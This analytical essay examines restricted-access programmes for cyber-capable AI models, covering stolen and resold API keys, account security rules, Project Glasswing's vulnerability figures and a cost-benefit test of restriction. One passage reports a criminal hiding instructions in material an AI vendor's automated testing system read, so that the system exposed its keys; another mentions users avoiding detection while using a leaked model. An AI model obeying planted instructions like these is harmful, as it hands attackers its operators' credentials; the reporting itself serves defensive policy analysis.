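David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 organisations each give access to 100 people, and that each person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of lending or losing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

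1 − (4,999 ÷ 5,000)^5,000 = 63%

Anthropic had chosen well-known companies, but confirming the identity of a company such as Apple does little to reduce this risk, because the risk grows with the number of people who have access.

### Stolen keys and resold access

Attackers who steal keys from an AI company's customers can sell them, or run their own attacks at the customers' expense, and the activity then appears to come from the customer. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters who stole AI keys while breaking into other companies. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company.

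A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacker built a scanner to search public software packages for keys that developers had left in by mistake. Another part of the tool spread requests across the working keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The targets included European political parties and media organisations. The hacker took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions.

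Identity checks on the keys' owners would not have prevented this, because the owners were genuine customers. Stolen keys also make monitoring harder, because one attacker's requests may look to the provider like a few odd requests from each of several customers. If the provider bans a customer whose key was stolen, it punishes the victim, and the attacker switches to another key.

Some thieves specifically target restricted models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read. The system followed them and exposed its keys for several AI providers. The criminal then used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never reached it. Anthropic says other groups have also sought restricted models through vendors, evaluators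 and trusted-access programmes.

These cases are mainly evidence about ordinary keys, since the hacking operations in the report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos. A thief would gain more from a key with approved status, because he would also get answers that the provider blocks for everyone else.

Many thieves sell keys to brokers instead of using them. The brokers supply resellers, who offer cheap access to leading models and replace each key when it stops working. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group claimed to sell discounted Claude access but sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, the malicious software stayed on the victim's computer and collected new credentials after the victim replaced the old ones.

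The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Providers can cut off resold access once they find it, but nobody can take back an open-weight model that an attacker has downloaded, so better account security would address only part of the rise.

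### What each security rule prevents

Approved customers have to follow stricter rules about signing in, API keys, devices and staff. Each rule guards against a different way that someone else could use their approval.

**Phishing-resistant sign-in.** In a common form of phishing, the thief sends the tester to a copy of the provider's sign-in page. She types her password and the one-time code from her phone, and his software immediately passes both to the real page. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies did something similar with identity checks at other online services. Victims completed a genuine check through a lookalike website, and the criminal copied the resulting session.

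A physical security key or passkey blocks this trick at sign-in. It uses a stored secret to respond to a random challenge from the website, but only at the web address where the tester registered it. The lookalike page has a different address, so the thief gets no response to pass on. Anthropic requires this kind of sign-in for Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and from 15 December 2026 for Defense Access. A key or passkey doesn't protect a session token that malware copies after the tester has signed in.

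Anthropic requires organisations at all three of its levels to replace API keys at least every seven days. This would have cut the three weeks of misuse to one week at most, if the thieves could not steal the replacement key. But a week is still a long time. In one break-in, the same ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

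Anthropic therefore requires Console workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access to turn off API keys, and Defense Access will stop allowing them on 15 December. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead. The customer's cloud service issues a signed statement identifying the program that will use Claude, and Anthropic checks the signature and gives the program a temporary credential. Developers then have no long-lasting key to leave in public code by mistake. But a thief who controls the machine running the program could still use the program's access.

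**Address allowlists.** Customers can use GPT-6 Cyber through its programming interface only from network addresses on an approved list. Someone who finds a customer's key in public code therefore can't use it from their own computer. The list gives less protection against a thief inside the customer's network, who can send requests from there. Anthropic asks its higher-level customers for outbound network controls, which limit the outside systems their computers can contact. These controls could make it harder for malware to send a stolen token to a thief.

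The limits of 75 and 25 users for Red Team and Specialized Access reduce the number of people who could lend or lose access. If each person had a 1 in 5,000 risk of leaking access (an invented figure), a team of 75 would have about a 1.5% chance of at least one leak, and a team of 25 about 0.5%. In the Console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and a customer that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

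Even if each team is limited in size, a large programme can still have many leaks. If 1,000 organisations each had 75 approved users, Anthropic could expect about 15 leaks at that rate. A provider with a large programme therefore needs a fast way to find and withdraw stolen access.

**Company accounts and devices.** Red Team customers must use accounts on their company's email domain and devices the company controls. If a tester leaves, the employer can close her account and take back the laptop, which it could not do with a personal account on a home computer. Specialized Access also requires malware protection on the devices and single sign-on, which lets the employer cut off someone's access to many services at once.

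**Background checks** are meant to keep out people who would sell or lend their access. They do not reveal undiscovered crimes, as the convictions of security professionals showed.

The rules protect against some failures much better than others:

| Rule | Key left in public code | Malware on a tester's computer | Tester who lends access on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | No effect | Stops stolen passwords, but not stolen sessions | Little effect |
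| Seven-day keys | Limits misuse to a week | Thief can take the next key | Tester can hand over the next key |
| No API keys | Prevents it | Thief may take over a session | Tester can share a session |
| Address allowlist | Blocks outsiders | Thief can work through the infected computer | Tester can let someone connect through work |
| User limits | Little effect | Fewer computers to infect | Fewer people to trust |
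| Managed devices | Little effect | Can block some malware | Employer may notice |
| Background checks | No effect | No effect | Exclude some people with a criminal record |

The last column is the weakest. If the hired tester signs in with his own security key, on his employer's laptop, and types whatever a friend asks him to, every technical check would pass because the approved person is at the keyboard. The forum member who worked for Anthropic's contractor may have helped in a similar way, though it is unclear from the reports whether that person shared the credentials willingly.

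### When the user works for someone else

A testing firm passes on the results of its access as part of its business. The provider approves the firm, but the firm works for shops and banks that the provider has not checked. Anthropic and OpenAI deal with this in different ways:

| Arrangement | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's staff use the model and give the client a finished report | Needs separate approval as a managed service | Excluded from ordinary Daybreak approval |
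| Clients use a security product but cannot direct the model or see its raw output | Needs separate approval, for Defense Access only | Excluded from ordinary Daybreak approval |
| Clients can type their own requests to the model | Not yet available | Excluded from ordinary Daybreak approval |

Anthropic bases its categories on how close the client gets to the model. In a managed service, the firm's staff must review everything the client receives, and the client never writes a prompt. A client who wants an exploit for a competitor's website has to persuade one of the firm's testers to request it from the model. This safeguard is useful as long as the tester is honest and attentive.

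A constrained product doesn't involve a tester. For example, the firm might build a website where customers upload code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers cannot ask for anything else, so the product's design has to prevent misuse. Anthropic asks what the product does, who uses it and how, and requires data retention. As with Anthropic's own code scanning, a thief could still submit the payment page's code, but Anthropic would see only a request from an approved company's product.

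If the firm's product let customers write their own prompts, the thief's prompts would reach Anthropic under the firm's approval. To Anthropic, this would look much like the use of a stolen key, even though the firm had agreed to the access and was charging for it. Anthropic is right not to accept applications for such products until it can identify the people using them.

OpenAI forbids customers from reselling Daybreak access, building it into a product or otherwise passing it on to outsiders. Companies that want to serve clients have to go through the partner programme described earlier. The rule is simpler than Anthropic's, but it is less clear about how small testing firms can qualify.

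Anthropic and OpenAI depend on firms to say when they are working for a client, because a request to test a payment page looks the same whether the page belongs to the firm or to a shop that hired it. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without approval, and OpenAI's terms forbid the practice, but each company has to find out first. The penalty should be a stronger deterrent to an established firm that relies on its access than to a front company that expects to use it once.

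Anthropic has a better arrangement for some outside platforms built on Claude. A user who wants Defense or Red Team Access there follows a link to Anthropic's verification portal and applies directly. Anthropic then knows which of the platform's users it has approved, and can withdraw one user's access without affecting the platform's other customers.

That would be hard to copy for a penetration test, because the client doesn't use the model. The shop relies on the firm, the firm chooses a tester, and the tester sends the shop a report that may contain a working exploit. The shop might forward the report to its freelance web designer, who could keep a copy even though the provider has no record of them.

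Suppose the provider is 95% sure of each of four things: that the firm is honest, that the person using its account is one of its testers, that the shop agreed to the test, and that the report stays with people who need it. If these are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. For a well-run firm, 95% might be realistic for the first two, but it is optimistic for the other two because the provider has almost no evidence about the shop.

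Anthropic's rules also make the shop less likely to supply any. If an organisation relies on outside testers, Anthropic tells it to have the testing firm apply for Red Team Access. This makes sense for checking skills and security, since the firm does the work, but it leaves out the shop, which is the only party that can give permission. If the shop had a verified account, it could confirm the test there, which would be simpler than publishing a key and signing a permission file. But whoever signed in might still lack the authority to agree to the test.

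## What restricted access gains and costs

Every check that keeps attackers out also delays or turns away some honest testers. Restricting a model is therefore worthwhile only if defenders gain a lot from having it first, attackers can't get something equally good elsewhere, and providers can tell the two groups apart well enough.

The idea of restricting access is older than the current programmes. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that AI developers should let people use a model through a service the developer controls, instead of giving out its files. The developer can then limit what people do with the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied similar reasoning to hacking capabilities in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). It described three policies a provider could choose: promote access widely, manage it with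 checks, or deny it by default. Even under the strictest policy, it said providers should favour legitimate defenders.

Project Glasswing restricted access tightly at first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and to no one else.

### Whether defenders gain from going first

Anthropic wanted Glasswing's members to repair their software before attackers had a model similar to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to help the members.

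Much of the industry accepts this argument. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter calling the interval a "defenders' window", according to *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they would profit if customers took the letter's advice.

A head start helps only if defenders use it to release and install repairs. Suppose the payment page's maintainer finds a flaw in May and the thief would find it in August. If she releases a repair in June and the shops install it in July, the thief can't use the flaw against them. If she is still working through a backlog in August, her early discovery has protected nobody. Releasing a repair can even help the thief if shops are slow to install it, because he can compare the old code with the new to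 find the flaw.

Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Of these, more than 33,000 were rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate could be too high if the partners that found the most flaws were the most likely to reply.

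The survey figures do not include how many of the flaws the partners repaired. Outsiders can follow repairs only for the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with these totals, as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
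| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May, when a copy of the dashboard posted by Openwall (2026) showed 97 repairs from 1,596 reports. But they made only 532 repairs in the 164 days between the two counts, or just over three a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to deal with the other 4,458 reports.

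Four years is probably too pessimistic. Many reports were recent, and some will need no repair, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without outside review. Even so, a head start of a few months is far too short to make the repairs at the current pace.

### The argument over Glasswing's results

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is even harsher. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 repairs, with just 15 more since September, and called this "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

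Garrity's count of repairs is too low because he used the findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard counts every reported flaw that maintainers have repaired. His September analysis, VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts*, noted that the dashboard showed 421 repairs at the time, so the increase since then was about 208, not 15.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Garrity also seems to have misread the more than 1,600 duplicates added since September as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The duplicates show instead that Anthropic overcounted its findings. Maintainers had already repaired 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for Garrity's worry.

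The complaint about the burden on maintainers is more convincing, because false reports leave volunteers less time for real ones. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, while the other nine still needed a decision.

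Curl is only one project, and researchers have searched it unusually thoroughly. Its results don't contradict the dashboard's 94.2% confirmation rate, because that rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. The rate also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer may never fix, so it measures how often Claude found a real bug rather than how often the report was useful.

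Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. He had good reason to want evidence, but publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

Anthropic's ledger is a partial solution. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, and changing a single word would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the finding wasn't rewritten. Until then, the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious.

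The partners may have repaired flaws much faster than the open-source volunteers, because a company that finds a flaw in its own software can assign paid staff to fix it. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 30 times as many per week as open-source projects patched from Anthropic's reports. The two sets of flaws may have differed in difficulty, but the gap suggests that repairs depend heavily on having staff to make them.

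That example also weakens the case for restriction. Claude Security ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic sold much more widely, so some defenders could evidently achieve a lot without the restricted model.

It is harder to tell how many attacks Glasswing has prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers ignore most published flaws anyway, and the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the most dangerous ones in time. When it launched a wider defence effort in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

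Getting access first therefore gives defenders an advantage, but they lose it if they can't repair flaws as fast as they find them. A provider that restricts a model to give defenders more time should also fund repairs. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing, a small sum compared with the $100 million in free usage it committed for finding and fixing flaws.

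### What attackers can use instead

Restricting the best model protects people only if attackers can't do equally well with another one. There is some evidence that restrictions work. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic found malicious hacking only on its less capable models, not on Fable or Mythos.

This covers only what Anthropic detected. An attacker skilled enough to get approved for Mythos might also be skilled enough to avoid detection. The group that reportedly got into Mythos Preview in April is said to have avoided using it for hacking so that it wouldn't be detected.

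According to the same report, attackers without the restricted models stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company and took records from thousands of customers of a software supplier. Anthropic adds that anyone can download attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which supply much of the software a model needs to carry out an attack step by step.

Many attacks don't need a leading model. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second sign-in step. The attacker used credentials stolen in earlier incidents. Keeping GPT-6 Cyber from this person would not have prevented the break-ins.

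A stronger model matters more against well-defended targets. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved a simulated network that July's leading model could not. An attacker limited to July's abilities might break into a poorly secured shop but fail against a bank. Restricting access probably prevents few ordinary break-ins but a larger share of the most difficult ones.

Some critics doubt that the restricted models are much better than others. Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting Mythos made little difference to attackers or to the excluded defenders. The GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing how well generative AI attacks or defends, so the dispute is hard to settle.

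Open-weight models are the most important alternative, because nobody can check who uses them or withdraw them after release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has linked the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks partly to cheap, capable open models. These models can also catch up with restricted ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic's report mentions one illicit case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. Someone who copied a restricted model's hacking skills this way could release them to everyone.

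Restricting access only delays attackers, and the delay becomes less valuable as open-weight models improve. A provider should set a date to review each restriction. Otherwise, it may keep security testers waiting for capabilities that attackers can already get by downloading an open-weight model.

### How well the checks need to work

A provider needs good checks because approval greatly changes what a user can do with the model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. Without approval, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. At the Defense Access level, they blocked 46. At the Red Team level, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

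An impostor who gets Red Team Access therefore gets everything the model can do on those tasks. Passing the checks described earlier is good evidence that a firm exists, weaker evidence that it is honest, and almost no evidence that a shop agreed to a test. A rich government could probably pass them with a convincing front company.

But imperfect checks are still useful if they stop most ordinary criminals and let a few spies through, as long as those spies could not do more damage than all the criminals put together. Spies who attack power grids might do that much damage, which is a good reason to keep the checks for Specialized Access much stricter.

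### A test of whether restriction pays

Restricting access is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, after allowing for attackers who switch to other tools, is greater than the value of the defensive work it stops or delays.

Suppose, with invented figures, that giving everyone full access to a model would let attackers do an extra $100 million of harm a year, and that restricting access would stop excluded defenders from doing work worth $40 million a year. If half the attackers switched to another model and did as much harm with it, restriction would prevent $50 million of harm, for a net gain of $10 million. If 70% switched, it would prevent only $30 million of harm, for a net loss of $10 million.

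In practice, people who switch may do less well, and defenders can switch too. Suppose that 80% of attackers and 30% of excluded defenders move to an open-weight model. Defenders might move less often because their employers have to approve new software, while a thief needs nobody's approval. If the open-weight model is half as effective as the restricted one, the calculation is:

Harm prevented: $100 million × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = $60 million

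Defensive work lost: $40 million × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = $34 million

Restriction then has a net benefit of $26 million. The result changes as the open-weight model improves:

| Effectiveness of the open-weight model | Harm prevented | Defensive work lost | Net benefit of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| 25% | $80 million | $37 million | $43 million |
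| 50% | $60 million | $34 million | $26 million |
| 75% | $40 million | $31 million | $9 million |
| 90% | $28 million | $29.2 million | −$1.2 million |
| 100% | $20 million | $28 million | −$8 million |

With these figures, restriction stops paying once the open-weight model is about 88% as effective as the restricted one.

A better open-weight model makes restriction harmful here only because attackers switch to it more readily than defenders do. If 80% of both groups switched, the gains and costs of restriction would shrink by the same percentage. Restriction would still be worthwhile, although its net benefit would fall from $60 million to $12 million as the open-weight model caught up. A provider or government that wants restriction to stay worthwhile should therefore help excluded defenders use the alternatives, for example by testing open-weight models for them.

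Leaks reduce the benefit too. If a tenth of attackers got access with false papers or a stolen key, restriction would prevent $54 million of harm in the calculation above instead of $60 million, and the net benefit would fall from $26 million to $20 million. A better open-weight model would reduce the benefit much more, so a provider with these figures should worry more about what attackers can download than about a modest rate of leaks.

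Nobody knows the real figures. The extra harm is especially uncertain, because one attack on a hospital network could outweigh a thousand thefts from shops. The test is still useful for finding out why people disagree. Schneier's view implies that other models are already highly effective, which puts him near the bottom of the table. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos implies that in April the company thought the real situation was near the top.

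A provider can also reduce the downside of restricting a model by sharing its results with people who can't use it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, which regularly scans projects that sign up, for free. The payment page's maintainer could get a list of possible flaws without approval to write exploits, but she would still have to work out which ones were real. Anthropic says that by the time of the announcement it had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws it had found, because it had too few people.

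### Individuals and small organisations

Restricting access affects some honest defenders more than others. Individuals who apply to Anthropic can get only Defense Access, which blocked 46 of the 50 tasks in Anthropic's test. A company employee with the same skills as an independent bounty hunter could apply for a level that blocked none of the 50. The tasks were difficult attacks, and the bounty hunter could still do a lot of other useful work.

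Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this rule, because an organisation supervises its staff, has a reputation to lose and usually controls the computers they use. But these safeguards may not make up for the larger number of people who could misuse the access. Peter Williams worked under all these restraints at Trenchant and still sold its exploits to a Russian broker. An individual with ten years of published research may well be safer than a two-year-old company.

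The first organisations to get access have also kept an advantage. Anthropic says Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, its highest level, and don't need fresh approval for current models. New applicants face an in-depth review that involves the US government. The original partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so a smaller competitor could have lost business because Anthropic hadn't chosen it in April. Anthropic needed to start with organisations it could check quickly, but this becomes a weaker justification for their advantage as time passes.

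Small organisations that get approval may still lack the money or staff to benefit. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. The August letter called for AI companies and governments to fund and support critical infrastructure operators with small budgets. A rural water company with one technician would probably benefit more from an engineer who can repair its systems than from approval to use the model.

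### Military, intelligence and police customers

Anthropic takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It thinks these organisations are more likely to pass on its models' capabilities or use them for another purpose. It doesn't rule them out. Such an organisation may do purely defensive work, such as protecting a police force's records.

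However, these customers may have a different kind of permission. An intelligence agency can have its own government's legal authority to break into a foreign network, but it won't have asked the network's owner. The break-in is legitimate under the agency's own law but unauthorised by the definition that applies to penetration testers. Checking the agency's identity and paperwork more carefully would not settle which standard a provider should use.

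OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says the company gives NATO's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models to help protect allied networks. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both input and output. OpenAI has also worked with European and Ukrainian cyber agencies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026).

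*NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers confirmed 95% of the AI-flagged issues they assessed. This is a better measure of how much the models helped than the number of tokens, which only shows how much they were used. But the issues the maintainers assessed may not be representative, and confirmed flaws still have to be repaired.

OpenAI describes this work as authorised defence, which is compatible with Anthropic's caution. The two companies may have been asked for different things. Still, one company could accept a defence contractor that the other turns away, and neither has published a rule precise enough for the contractor to predict whether it will be accepted.

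### Countries that could compel access

Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, including "the risk that access could be compelled". A government might order a company to hand over its account, or to run requests for the security service. Even an honest applicant could be unable to refuse.

If Anthropic denies access to a firm in such a country that makes hospital software, the local security service loses one possible route to the model. But hospitals elsewhere may use the same software, and their patients stay exposed to flaws that the firm could have found with the model. The firm's competitors in trusted countries also gain an advantage unrelated to how careful they are.

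Nearly every government, including those of the United States and its allies, can compel companies in some circumstances. A provider therefore has to judge how likely a government is to use such powers, and for what. Anthropic's published explanation names no countries and gives no threshold. This avoids a diplomatic argument and perhaps lets Anthropic treat unusual cases fairly, but a rejected firm can't tell whether the problem is its conduct or the country where it is based.

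A provider could reduce this drawback by running the scan of the hospital software itself and sending the firm only the flaws and suggested repairs. The security service could demand those too, so the provider would have to weigh the danger of it getting a list of flaws against the greater danger of it getting a model that can find flaws in other software.

### Who should decide

OpenAI and Anthropic currently make most of these decisions themselves. Governments, professional accreditation bodies and system owners could each take over some of them, but they have different knowledge and different reasons to be unfair:

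| Who decides | What they know best | Whom they answer to | What a rejected applicant can do | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | How the applicant uses its models | Investors, customers and courts | Apply again, or try a competitor | It sells access and may favour large customers |
| Government | Official registers and secret intelligence | Its own courts and voters | Depends on the country, and secrecy may get in the way | It may hack other countries and prefer its own firms |
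| Accreditation body | A tester's skill and professional conduct | Mostly its members | Often a formal complaint | Members may gain by keeping competitors out |
| System owner | Whether it agreed to this test | Its customers and regulators | Usually nothing, since the owner may refuse | It may block tests that would embarrass it |

AI companies can act fastest against misuse, and only they can see it on their own systems. But they also judge their own decisions. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access after granting it, and its published rules mention no independent appeal. If Anthropic withdrew access because of a mistaken alarm, it would lose one customer, but a testing firm that had promised a client work with Claude could lose the contract.

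Government involvement makes most sense for Specialized Access, because a government has to deal with the consequences if a test of a power grid goes wrong. However, only the US government takes part in Anthropic's review. A Danish power company would have to satisfy the US government, which Danish voters can't remove, before it could test Danish equipment with these models. The Danish authorities would probably know more about the company than the US government would.

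Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. It would be better to let each country's cyber agency confirm the facts about local applicants. OpenAI already works with several European agencies, but they only use its models and don't decide who else may use them.

Accreditation bodies know more about security testing than most civil servants, and they can discipline a tester who breaks the rules. But they would work badly as the only route to access. Britain's proposed legal defence, which reportedly relies on accreditation, would cover about 300 of some 75,000 security workers. Self-taught researchers would have to meet terms set by the profession's existing members, some of whom compete with them for work.

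Unlike the others, system owners know whether they agreed to a particular test. But they can't judge whether a tester will misuse an exploit against somebody else. They also shouldn't have a veto over research on software that anyone may legally install, because a company with badly written software could use it to stop outsiders from finding the flaws.

These decisions would be more reliable if whoever knew most about each one made it. An accreditation body or a bounty platform could vouch for the tester, and the shop could confirm the test. The AI company could still suspend an account when it saw signs of misuse, and somebody outside the company would hear appeals. Governments would review only the few applications that involve critical systems. Setting this up would take longer than putting a form on a provider's website, and the outside body would need enough money to hire reviewers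 who understand exploits.

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it similarly suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be the best place for work of this kind. Such a body could serve several AI companies, which would help against attackers who use several services, like the one in the GAO's report. If one company caught an impostor, the others could reject the same person and prevent further damage.

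A shared decision would also spread mistakes. A tester whom OpenAI wrongly rejects can still apply to Anthropic, but under a common register, one misread passport could exclude her from every leading model. The body running the register would therefore need to tell applicants why it refused them and correct errors within days, neither of which OpenAI or Anthropic now promises.
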